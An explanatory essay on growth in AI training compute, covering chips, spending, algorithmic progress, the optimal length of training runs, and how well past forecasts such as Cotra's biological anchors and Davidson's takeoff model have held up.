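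Later data support a rate between these extremes. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended summarizing growth as 4–5x a year for both notable and frontier models. Its dashboard now shows frontier language models growing 5x a year since 2020, which means doubling every 5.2 months and growing about 10,000-fold in total. The 90% interval is 4x to 6x a year. If growth continues within that range, a run 100 times the size of today's largest is 2.6 to 3.3 years away.

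The most recent part of the trend is the least certain because developers have published no compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026 (those with private parameters). Outsiders must estimate the compute from the type and number of chips, the length of the run and an assumed utilisation. A twofold error in any one of these causes a twofold error in the estimate.

A developer's newest model may also use less training compute than an earlier one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. The compute trend for the largest models can therefore continue while some leading developers use less compute for their next release.

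### Chips, time and money

The growth has a physical breakdown, into faster chips, more chips and longer runs. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each from 2018 on:

- Speed per chip: 1.41x a year
- Number of chips in a run: 1.69x a year
- Length of a run: 1.53x a year

On a logarithmic scale, faster chips accounted for about 27% of the growth, more chips for 41% and longer runs for 33%. Multiplying the three growth rates gives 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch measured for training compute directly, because many models lack data on one or more of the factors. For models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3x a year. Utilisation may also have improved by around 1.1x a year, but Epoch had estimates for only 22 models and left it out.

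Epoch AI estimates, based on 38 models, that the length of training runs for the largest language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. Runs cannot keep getting longer at that rate, because a run that lasts too long finishes on outdated chips and methods.

Pilz and colleagues studied clusters instead of training runs. Among systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened between 2019 and 2025, computing speed grew 2.5x a year, because the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6x a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9x a year, so speed per dollar improved by about 1.3x a year. That rate is at the lower end of the range for chips alone, and it accounts for servers and networks as well as chips, but not buildings or power plants. It is only a rough guide, since Pilz and colleagues found only 10–20% of such clusters and expect a typical cost estimate to be accurate only to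 within a factor of three.

Company-owned clusters grew faster, at 3.0x a year when Pilz and colleagues counted each chip's speed in its fastest number format. Multiplying this by 1.4x for longer runs gives 4.2x, the same as the growth in the largest runs between 2018 and 2024. The largest company clusters were also about ten times as fast as the largest training runs needed. In principle, a company could have made a run several times larger by using chips assigned to experiments and customers, without buying any more. The date of a record run therefore depends partly on how a company divides up its existing computing power.

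Growth in training compute can be split into growth in spending and growth in FLOP per dollar. Cottier and colleagues examined 41 models that ranked among the ten largest at their release and found that spending grew 2.4x a year. Multiplied by 1.4x a year for FLOP per dollar, that gives 3.4x, less than training compute actually grew. Part of the gap may be statistical, because the top of their interval for spending growth, 2.9x, gives 4.1x. The one-off gain from 16-bit tensor cores, which the 1.4x trend leaves out, probably explains some of the rest.

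The growth rate of training costs also depends on which models are included. When Cottier and colleagues removed models trained on Google's TPUs, whose costs they had to estimate, growth rose to about 3x a year. Epoch's dashboard now shows costs rising 3.5x a year. Multiplying that by the 1.4x annual growth in compute per dollar gives compute growth of 4.9x a year, close to the observed 5x. At that rate, the hundredfold run is 2.9 years away.

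The two cost rates lead to different budgets. Cottier and colleagues started from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023 and projected that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. If costs grow 3.5x a year instead, the same calculation gives almost $5 billion.

Grok 4 provides a crude check on the two growth rates. Its compute would cost $0.9 billion to rent at the Olmo price, and Cottier and colleagues found that owners pay about half the rental cost, which gives around $460 million. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4, so its cost implies growth of 2.9x a year, between the two rates. One model with an estimated FLOP count is not enough to establish the growth rate, but 2.4x is probably too low for recent years.

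If the 3.5x is right and longer runs account for 1.4x of it, spending on hardware grew 2.5x a year. Higher spending would then account for 58% of the growth in training compute, and longer runs and better price-performance for about 21% each. Epoch AI also finds that spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute since 2010, which was 4.4x a year.

### When the target is a capability

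A buyer usually cares about a model's capabilities rather than its FLOP count. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, C₁ shrinks by a factor of 3ᵗ after t years. Solving the equation again adds ln 3 to the denominator, which gives the 2.0 years in the table. By then the run needs only 11 times the compute of today's largest run, though its effective compute is still 100 times as large.

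The 3x rate is much less certain than the others, and Epoch AI gives it an interval of 2x to 6x. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of language models that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, which is a 2.8x improvement per year. Their total improvement for 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold, though over eleven full years that averages 2.5x per year. Models with better algorithms also tended to have more compute, so a statistical fit can attribute the effects of one to the other. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the total about tenfold, which would leave around 2x per year.

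*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to separate gains due to better algorithms from gains due to more compute. It first combines scores from many tests into a single capability scale. It then measures how much capability rises with compute within each of three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family has four models of different sizes, trained with the same algorithms and data. Any improvement among leading models beyond what their extra compute explains counts as algorithmic progress.

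The central result is 6x a year, but estimates vary widely across the three families. The first Llama family gives 5x, Llama 2 gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. When capability rises less with compute within a family, the method attributes more of the general improvement to algorithms. According to the paper, the Llama 3.1 result is suspect, but there is no strong reason to drop it.

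*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of using a model to reach a given score on difficult tests fell 5x to 10x a year between April 2024 and November 2025. For open models, which any company can host and on which sellers' profits should therefore be small, the price fell about 3x a year after dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware. This agrees with the usual figure for training, but it measures the price of using models. A developer can lower that price by training a small model for longer, which saves nothing on training.

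### Gains that appear only at scale

The formula assumes that algorithms improve each year regardless of how much compute developers use. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) present evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time, measuring how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, reduced it by 7.9x, less than the 21.7x obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test, the total stayed below 100x, far short of 22,000x.

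The difference may come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer's efficiency advantage grew with compute, from 7.9x at one level of prediction error to 29x at a lower one. If that trend held up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a large run in 2023, even an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

Another gain that grew with scale came from a better balance between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended increasing data more slowly than parameters. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that increasing both in equal proportion gives the lowest prediction error for a given amount of compute. This correction gave a 3.7x gain at the 2023 scale. Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a 3,360-fold improvement in total, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer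 and the new balance make up 88% of it.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which architecture is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs with the same compute grows 63% a year, although nobody has invented anything new. Their advantage over dense transformers stays at 2x, so the yearly progress measured from that baseline is zero.

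A projection that starts from today's models should count only gains over those models. A transformer's growing advantage over an LSTM is already part of how the transformer improves with more compute. Adding the historical efficiency gain of 3x a year on top of growing compute budgets may count some of that improvement twice.

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the Olmo model, so the 2023 figures are long extrapolations and are sensitive to small errors in the slopes. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data quality, and their reconstruction still falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. It also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this training was worth as much as a tenfold increase in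 pretraining compute, though such models cost more to use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cannot show whether the rate of progress depends on scale, because it lacks the data and assumes the same rate at every scale.

Some improvements do help at every scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models with and without several well-known changes. The changes they had classed as independent of compute, such as a better way of encoding word positions, together gave a gain of up to 3.5x. Those they had classed as dependent on compute made the smaller models worse and made roughly no difference to the larger ones. They estimate the transformer's gain at 20–50x from published translation results, which is consistent with an advantage that starts small and grows.

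The estimate you choose changes how long you wait for a capability that, with today's algorithms, would take 100 times the compute of today's largest run. The table is based on the same assumptions as before, that price-performance grows 1.4x a year and budgets grow 2.4x a year.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 3.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | at most about 1.5x | 2.8 years |
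| Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | 2.1x | 2.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8x | 2.0 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3x | 2.0 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x (1x to 50x) | 1.5 years (3.8 to 0.9) |

The same problem arises in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which models AI systems speeding up AI research. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, more than those of any other input to the model. That rate alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether the speed-up would sustain itself.

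While budgets grow quickly, most of these estimates put the wait within a year or so of each other, but the disagreement matters much more if spending levels off. If budgets stay flat and price-performance improves 1.4x a year, the capability would become affordable in 3.2 years with algorithmic progress of 3x a year, or in 6.2 years with the 1.5x that Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale results allow. If the large gains of the past needed growing compute, freezing budgets would also slow algorithmic progress, and the longer wait would be the better guess.

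## Is it better to start a run now or wait for better chips?

A developer who can already afford a training run may do better to postpone it, because the same money will buy more computing speed later. But if the model has to be ready by a certain date, a later start leaves less time for training. This tradeoff implies a best length for a training run, which limits how much developers can increase compute by training for longer.

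### Deriving the best length

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget B and a fixed deadline T. The whole budget goes on chips on the day the run starts, and the developer uses those chips until the deadline. Speed per dollar grows exponentially, so at time t it is H₀ × e^(gt), where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A run that lasts L years has to start at T − L, and its total compute is

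C(L) = B × H₀ × e^(g(T − L)) × L

A larger L means more time to compute, but it also means buying earlier and getting slower chips. The derivative shows which effect is stronger:

dC/dL = B × H₀ × e^(g(T − L)) × (1 − gL)

Everything in front of the last bracket is positive, so compute rises with L until gL reaches 1 and then falls. The best length is therefore L = 1/g.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses Epoch's estimate that GPU price-performance doubles every 2.46 years. That makes g about 0.281 and the best run length 3.55 years. Starting a one-year run a month earlier adds 8.3% to its length and lowers the chips' speed per dollar by 2.3%, so it is worth doing. For a five-year run, the extra month adds only 1.7% to the length, which doesn't make up for the 2.3% loss in speed.

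Compute falls slowly on either side of the best run length. A run half that long still gets 82% of the maximum, and a run twice that long gets 74%.

### The astronomers' version

A group at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory reached the same threshold in 1999 from a different starting point. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, fixed the size of the job instead of the deadline and asked when it would finish soonest. They assumed that the speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a job takes N months on today's computer, and its owner waits s months before buying one, it finishes after

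s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

Waiting pays only if N is more than 18 ÷ ln 2, or 26 months. Each month of waiting makes the computer about 3.9% faster, and 3.9% of a job is more than a month only if the job takes longer than 26 months. For such a job, the best wait is 26 × ln(N ÷ 26) months, after which the computation itself always takes 26 months. A job that would take 41.2 months today finishes 3.25 months sooner if its owner first takes a year off. (Gottbrath and colleagues suggest the beach.)

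The 26-month limit equals 1/g for an 18-month doubling time, so it follows the same rule as training runs. *Computational Asteroseismology* (2001), which cites the limit, also gives an example of how fast hardware aged at the time. Soon after a custom parallel computer was finished, processor speeds had quadrupled, and 16 new processors could have matched the whole machine.

Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, describes a race between a research group that starts at once and a rival that waits for a faster computer. For a calculation that would take the first group five years, the rival does best to wait 1.8 years and finishes about a year earlier. Frenkel concludes that nobody should buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years. He also warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

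All AI developers train their models for far less than 3.55 years, so steady improvement in chips is not by itself a reason to delay a normal run.

### Money and algorithms also improve

A developer who waits may also have a larger budget and better algorithms. If budgets and algorithmic efficiency also grow exponentially, their growth rates add to that of hardware, and the best length for a training run becomes 1 ÷ (the sum of the rates). Sevilla and colleagues took their rate of algorithmic progress from a 2020 study of image classifiers, which found a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years, or a rate of 0.54 a year. For budgets they used 1.03 a year, the growth rate of training compute minus that of hardware price-performance.

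| What improves | Chips bought | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | at the start | 3.6 years |
| Chips, algorithms | at the start | 1.2 years |
| Chips, budgets | at the start | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets, algorithms | at the start | 6.5 months |
| Chips, budgets | throughout the run | 3.6 years |
| Chips, budgets, algorithms | throughout the run | 10.2 months |

The second row is the source of the 2022 article's main conclusion, that large runs will probably last less than 14–15 months.

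The best length for a run is longer if the developer can buy chips during the run. Next year's money can then go toward a run that has already started, so the developer has no incentive to wait for a bigger budget, and the best length goes back up from 9.1 months to 3.6 years. Sevilla and colleagues assume, however, that the developer must choose an algorithm at the start and keep it, so the best length falls to 10.2 months when algorithms are improving too.

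That assumption is a little too strict. In *Trinity Large*, Arcee AI reports that it trained the model of that name on three successive data mixtures and, after 5 trillion tokens, increased the amount of text processed between updates. A developer who can adopt improvements partway through a run has less reason to wait for them.

In 2025 Epoch AI revised the estimate with algorithms improving 3x a year and price-performance 1.35x:

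1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

The interval for the best run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Algorithmic progress makes up nearly four-fifths of the denominator, so the result depends mostly on the least certain rate. If algorithms improve 2.1x a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, the best length is 11.5 months. At the 1.5x a year from their small-scale experiments, it is 17 months. The rate for chips matters much less. If a dollar never bought more computing than it does today, the best length would still be 11 months with algorithmic progress of 3x a year.

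Epoch AI left growing budgets out of the revision because, with some engineering effort, developers can add new chips during a run. But the last row of the table, which Epoch added to the 2022 article in May 2026, shows that budgets still matter. A better algorithm makes every chip more productive, including those bought later, so the more chips a developer expects to add, the more it gains by waiting for the algorithm. With the 2025 rates, and budgets growing 2.4x a year, the same method gives about seven months.

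### Rented and reused chips

In this calculation, an owner who buys chips for a single run pays nothing extra to use them for another month. A renter pays for each month, so renting a hundred chips for ten months costs as much as renting a thousand for one. If the rent for a given amount of computing is falling, the cheapest plan is to wait until just before the deadline and rent a huge number of chips for a short time, so the formula no longer gives a best run length above zero.

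Sevilla and colleagues expect this only when a run needs a small part of the capacity on the market, which is not true of the largest runs. The number of chips that can share a job is also limited, because more chips have to move more data between them. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, a run of at most three months can't efficiently exceed 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 40 times the compute of Grok 4, because beyond that size moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. Renters who waited in 2026 would also have paid more, since rents went up.

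The derivation also ignores the fact that owners can reuse their chips, which is probably its most serious flaw. It counts the full purchase price as a cost of one run, as if the chips were worthless afterwards, but GPT-4's training used up about a twentieth of the value of its hardware. A developer who can reuse a cluster after three months loses little by buying it shortly before the deadline, and so has much less reason to make the run long.

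### How long real runs last

The largest language models have trained for well under 8.6 months. In Epoch AI's list of run lengths, GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020 and GPT-4 took 95 days in 2023. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100 days, the largest Llama 3.1 model took 89, and Grok 3, from February 2025, took 90. Two runs on the list exceeded the 8.6-month limit, but neither produced a language model. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained for 296 days. DreamerV3, which learned to play games and control simulated bodies, trained for 272 days with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's compute.

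A 2023 test of the theory used 95 runs with known lengths and hardware. The longest lasted six months, within every version of the limit except the shortest, which was 5.4 months at the time. This is weak support, since developers might have kept their runs short for many other reasons.

The theory did much worse at explaining how developers make decisions. The average run used a type of GPU that was 2.5 years old and offered only about half the speed per dollar of the best one available. If developers were trading training time against better hardware, shorter runs should have used better chips than longer runs in the same year, but the data showed no such pattern, even among the largest runs. Several researchers said they did not plan around future chips because they could not predict them well enough.

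Developers usually have little reason to delay a training run, because new chips arrive in jumps, typically a year or two apart. If the next generation doubles speed per dollar, a three-month job will take six weeks on it for the same money. Waiting then finishes the job sooner only if the new chips are less than six weeks away. With a new generation every two years, that is true of about one in sixteen possible start dates. At other times, waiting a few weeks delays the run without providing better chips.

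Arcee AI faced this choice when it trained Trinity Large, released in early 2026. Pretraining took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's new B300s. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that the run would probably have taken two to three months on the previous generation, Hopper, "and by that point, we're in a completely new generation of models". By those figures, Arcee could have waited one to two months for the B300s and still finished as soon as it would have on Hopper. Its budget also limited the run, since it covered just over 30 days on the machines.

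Sevilla and colleagues defend the theory by pointing to competition. Many laboratories start runs at different times, whether or not they calculate the best length. Of the runs that finish in a given quarter, the one closest to the best length should produce the model trained with the most compute, and the other laboratories fall behind.

When the best length is 8.6 months, a three-month run that ends on the same day still gets 67% as much effective compute, which weakens the argument. A laboratory can make up the difference by buying 50% more chips, and budgets differ between laboratories by much more than that. Competition for compute alone would therefore not eliminate three-month runs, such as those for GPT-4 and Grok 3, which were among the largest models of their time.

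The theory is more convincing as an upper limit on run length. A developer with reasons to finish early will stop before the optimal length, and hardly anyone has a reason to go far beyond it. Most factors the calculation omits also favour shorter runs. When progress is uncertain, tying up money in one long project is risky. Large clusters also break down often. According to Meta's log of its OPT training run, the team could not keep 128 machines going for more than a day or two at a time. Developers probably also weigh how much a model is still improving against the customers and attention they would lose by releasing it later.

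### When runs stop getting longer

Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute after 2018. Epoch AI projects that if training runs for the largest language models keep lengthening by 1.4x a year, they will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in compute would then fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. At that rate, a run using 100 times the compute of today's largest would be 3.6 years away instead of 2.9.

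Training runs may already have stopped getting longer, well short of the limit. Epoch's 1.4x is an average since 2020, and most of the increase in its list came before GPT-4. Even if runs had started getting longer again right after Grok 3, they would not reach 8.6 months until the spring of 2028.

Compute kept growing anyway. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much as GPT-4 in a slightly shorter run, or 4.3x a year over the 23 months between them. All of that growth came from faster chips, more chips, or better utilisation. Two models with estimated compute figures are limited evidence, but they suggest that bigger clusters can replace longer runs, at least for a while. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. Between 2018 and 2024, the combined speed of the chips in the largest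 runs grew only about 2.4x a year.

If runs have levelled off at three months, developers could get nearly three times as much compute from the same cluster by training up to the limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes that future runs will last between two and nine months. A given cluster delivers 4.5 times as much compute in nine months as in two, and the compute used in the largest runs has been growing by about that factor each year.

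Pretraining times also exclude the later stages of training. Arcee's 33 days did not include them, and Arcee AI writes that its competitors' reinforcement learning runs go on for months. A model's total training time can therefore keep rising even while pretraining stays at three months. The choice between starting now and waiting may also matter less for reinforcement learning, because a developer can start from an existing model and stop whenever there is something worth releasing.

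## How well have forecasts from hardware trends done?

For decades, forecasters have used the growth of computing power to estimate when AI will match people. These forecasts also depend on a guess at how much computing such an AI needs, which nobody can check until someone builds one. A forecast can therefore give the wrong date even if its growth rates, which anyone can check a few years later, turn out to be right.

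### Moravec's cheap computers

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a program would need about a billion instructions a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. The whole brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s, based on the fall in computing prices.

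Moravec's forecast was about right. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers that cost $1,599 at its launch in 2022, can perform up to about 0.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic. These operations are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions, but at 40% growth a year, a threefold error in the comparison would move the date by only about three years.

Moravec expected intelligent programs to follow soon after the hardware, because AI had tended to improve as fast as researchers' computers did. But his estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second is for running a mind and leaves out the computation needed to produce one. A computer of that speed would take about 160,000 years to complete Grok 4's training run. The computers that mattered for AI in the 2020s were clusters that cost far more than anything Moravec would have called cheap.

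Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

### The 3.4-month doubling

In OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. They gave no end date, but they thought the trend could well continue and that people should prepare for systems far more capable than those of 2018.

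The trend implied that the compute used in the largest training runs would grow about 550x in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, but it grew 1.5x. Extended to mid-2025, the trend implies a training run with about 70,000 times the compute of Grok 4's.

In their own *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that such a trend had to stop. Training costs would soon approach the size of the US economy, chips would run short, and splitting a model across more chips would get harder. They concluded that AI could not rely on more compute alone for another decade and would need better algorithms.

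If training compute doubles every 3.4 months, it grows 11.5x a year. If the compute a dollar buys grows only 1.4x a year, the cost of the largest training run rises about 8x a year. Starting from $5 million in 2020, that cost would reach about $13 trillion in 2027, close to half the yearly output of the United States.

Lohn and Musser were right about the 3.4-month doubling trend, which had already ended when they wrote. But a slower trend stayed affordable for longer than their conclusion suggested. Frontier training compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020, and the cost of the largest runs rose from $40 million for GPT-4 to roughly half a billion dollars for Grok 4. At 5x a year, the cost of the $5 million run takes twelve years to reach $25 trillion instead of seven.

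### How Cotra's biological anchors work

The most influential forecast of this kind came from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety. In 2020 it asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Her report forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", which *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, describes as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Cotra treated compute as the main bottleneck. The advantage of this approach, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, is that FLOP are concrete enough to measure and project.

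Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Open Philanthropy defines this as the amount that would have let experts in 2020 train the model if they'd had two to five years to experiment. Cotra spread her probability over six hypotheses about the amount, most of which use the brain as a guide.

| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Weight |
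|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
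| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

For the neural-network hypotheses, Cotra used a formula that *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* quotes:

training FLOP ≈ F × H × K × P

F is the compute the model uses per second of its own experience, and H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience it needs for one useful piece of feedback. The parameter count P and a constant K determine how many pieces of feedback it needs. The training compute required is proportional to H, so lengthening the horizon from a second to a day multiplies it by 86,400. The requirements for the three horizons therefore differ by several orders of magnitude, although the network is the same size in each.

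The rest of the model projects how much compute a developer can afford:

- Price-performance: the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025.
- Spending: the largest run costs $1 billion in 2025. After that, spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Algorithms: the compute requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis, up to a limit.

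For each year, Cotra multiplied spending by FLOP per dollar to get the largest affordable training run. She also had a distribution of how much compute transformative AI might require, with the requirements falling over time because of algorithmic progress. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of that distribution below the largest affordable run, and it reaches 50% in about 2050. This is the waiting-time calculation with a distribution of possible requirements instead of a single C₁.

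### Grading the inputs

| Input | Cotra's forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar, 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ (Olmo 3, at $2 an hour) |
| Cost of the largest run, 2025 | $1 billion | $0.5–0.9 billion (Grok 4) |
| Compute of the largest run, 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
| Growth in spending after 2025 | 1.4x a year | 2.4–3.5x a year up to 2025 |
| Algorithmic progress | about 1.3x a year | about 3x a year, disputed |

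Cotra's figures are in 2020 dollars, which were worth about 25% more, but that hardly changes the comparison. The forecast in the third row, which is the product of the first two, is impressive. In 2020, when the largest language model, GPT-3, had used about 10²³ FLOP, Cotra forecast the record five years later to within about 25%.

Other forecasters did far worse. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, even the group's high-end estimate put the most expensive run of 2025 at about $70 million. Using the tournament's forecasts for hardware, spending and algorithms in Cotra's model moves the median date from about 2050 to about 2090.

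Cotra was less accurate about the years after 2025. She expected spending growth to slow to 1.4x a year, but so far there is no sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, against $433 million in all of 2023. These figures cover everything the companies do with their chips, so the cost of the largest training run may have grown more slowly. Cotra also didn't account for training runs getting longer.

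Her largest error was in algorithmic progress. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes her admitting that she spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's 2020 paper on image classifiers, which Sevilla and colleagues later used for the best run length. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had halved every 16 months, which is progress of 1.7x a year.

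Cotra then lowered the rate. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test with a clear score, but not for a transformative model that nobody has trained yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her reasons were sensible, but the adjustment moved her estimate further from later findings. Alexander argues that the paper itself was a poor guide because image classification was an easy task by then, with most of the large gains already made, and progress is faster on harder tasks.

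Cotra's 1.3x a year is lower than almost all later estimates, which range from 2.1x or less, based on Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, to 3–4x in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

### What the errors did to the date

The table gives a rough estimate of how much each error matters. Alexander puts Cotra's typical requirement twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute, which makes it about 10³⁵ FLOP. The table starts from Cotra's forecast of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025, applies each rate of algorithmic progress starting in 2020, and leaves out her limits on spending and algorithmic gains.

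| Assumptions after 2025 | Requirement met |
|---|---|
| Cotra's rates (training compute 1.9x a year, algorithms 1.3x) | 2045 |
| Algorithms 1.7x, as Hernandez and Brown found | 2040 |
| Algorithms 2.1x | 2036 |
| Algorithms 3x | 2033 |
| Training compute 5x, algorithms 1.3x | 2035 |
| Training compute 5x, algorithms 3x | 2030 |

Cotra's downward adjustment accounts for five years. Replacing her algorithmic rate with 3x a year brings the date forward by twelve years, which supports Alexander's view that one bad parameter caused most of the error. But his account is weakened by the fifth row, where keeping her algorithmic rate and letting training compute grow 5x a year brings the date forward by ten years. Cotra's forecasts of hardware and spending look so good partly because Alexander and others check them against 2025. If spending growth soon slows, her forecast for the years after 2025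 will look better than it does now.

The 2050 forecast could still be right, because nobody has built transformative AI and 2050 is still far off. Alexander calls it about twenty years too late based on newer forecasts, which mostly fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040.

### Davidson's model and its report card

In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's model to cover the period in which AI gradually takes over work. His *Takeoff Speeds* model estimates the share of tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. In the model, AI that can do some research tasks speeds up further research, and AI that impresses investors attracts more money. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) describes a moment of "wakeup", after which investment grows faster. With these additions, the model's estimate for when AI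 could do essentially every job was about 2040.

John Crox graded the model two years later in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). Much of Alexander's review draws on this update, but the two differ on important numbers.

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year and that it grew 10.7x. Crox gives about 2.5x for Davidson's model and about 12x for the later evidence (4x for training compute multiplied by 3x for algorithms). In Davidson's settings, world output grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips grows 19%, and the share of computing used for training grows 55%, which together give 1.9x. Multiplying by about 1.2x for software gives 2.3x before counting population growth and slow improvement in chips, which is consistent with Crox's 2.5x. Cotra's rates after 2025 multiply to a similar 2.4x.

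The 3.6x is probably a mistake. Alexander uses the same number elsewhere for the observed growth in training compute alone, and 3.6 times 3.0 is roughly his 10.7. The forecasters' error was therefore larger than in his comparison. By Crox's figures, a given increase in effective compute takes 2.7 times as long at the expected rate as it does at the later rate.

According to Alexander, Davidson's model gives a corrected date of about 2030 with Epoch's growth rates. But in Crox's update, those rates alone move the date only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox reached 2030 by also lowering the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000.

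| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| New growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's headline forecast of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios. Growth slows in the central scenario, which gives 2027–28, and in the conservative one, which gives 2035. In the aggressive scenario, growth continues at its current rates, which gives 2026.

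He got the lower requirement by starting from existing systems. He assumed that models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he estimated their effective compute, measured relative to 2022 algorithms, at 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson had judged that going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes 100 times as much effective compute, and that going from 20% to all of them takes another 10,000 times as much. A system at 2.5% is about a third of the way through the first stage on a logarithmic scale, so doing all the tasks would take roughly 200,000 times its effective compute, or 2 × 10³² FLOP.

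There is little evidence for the 2.5% figure, which Crox says is hard to ground in data. He cites tests in which models matched skilled people on research and software tasks lasting from half an hour to a few hours. Davidson judged the size of the remaining gap, partly from how animal behaviour changes with brain size. In the conservative scenario, Crox assumed 1% and a wider gap, which raised the requirement to 10³⁵. He calls the change in the requirement the more debatable of his two updates and attributes about half of the shift to the growth rates. The growth rates are based on data, but the forecast reaches 2030 only with both changes.

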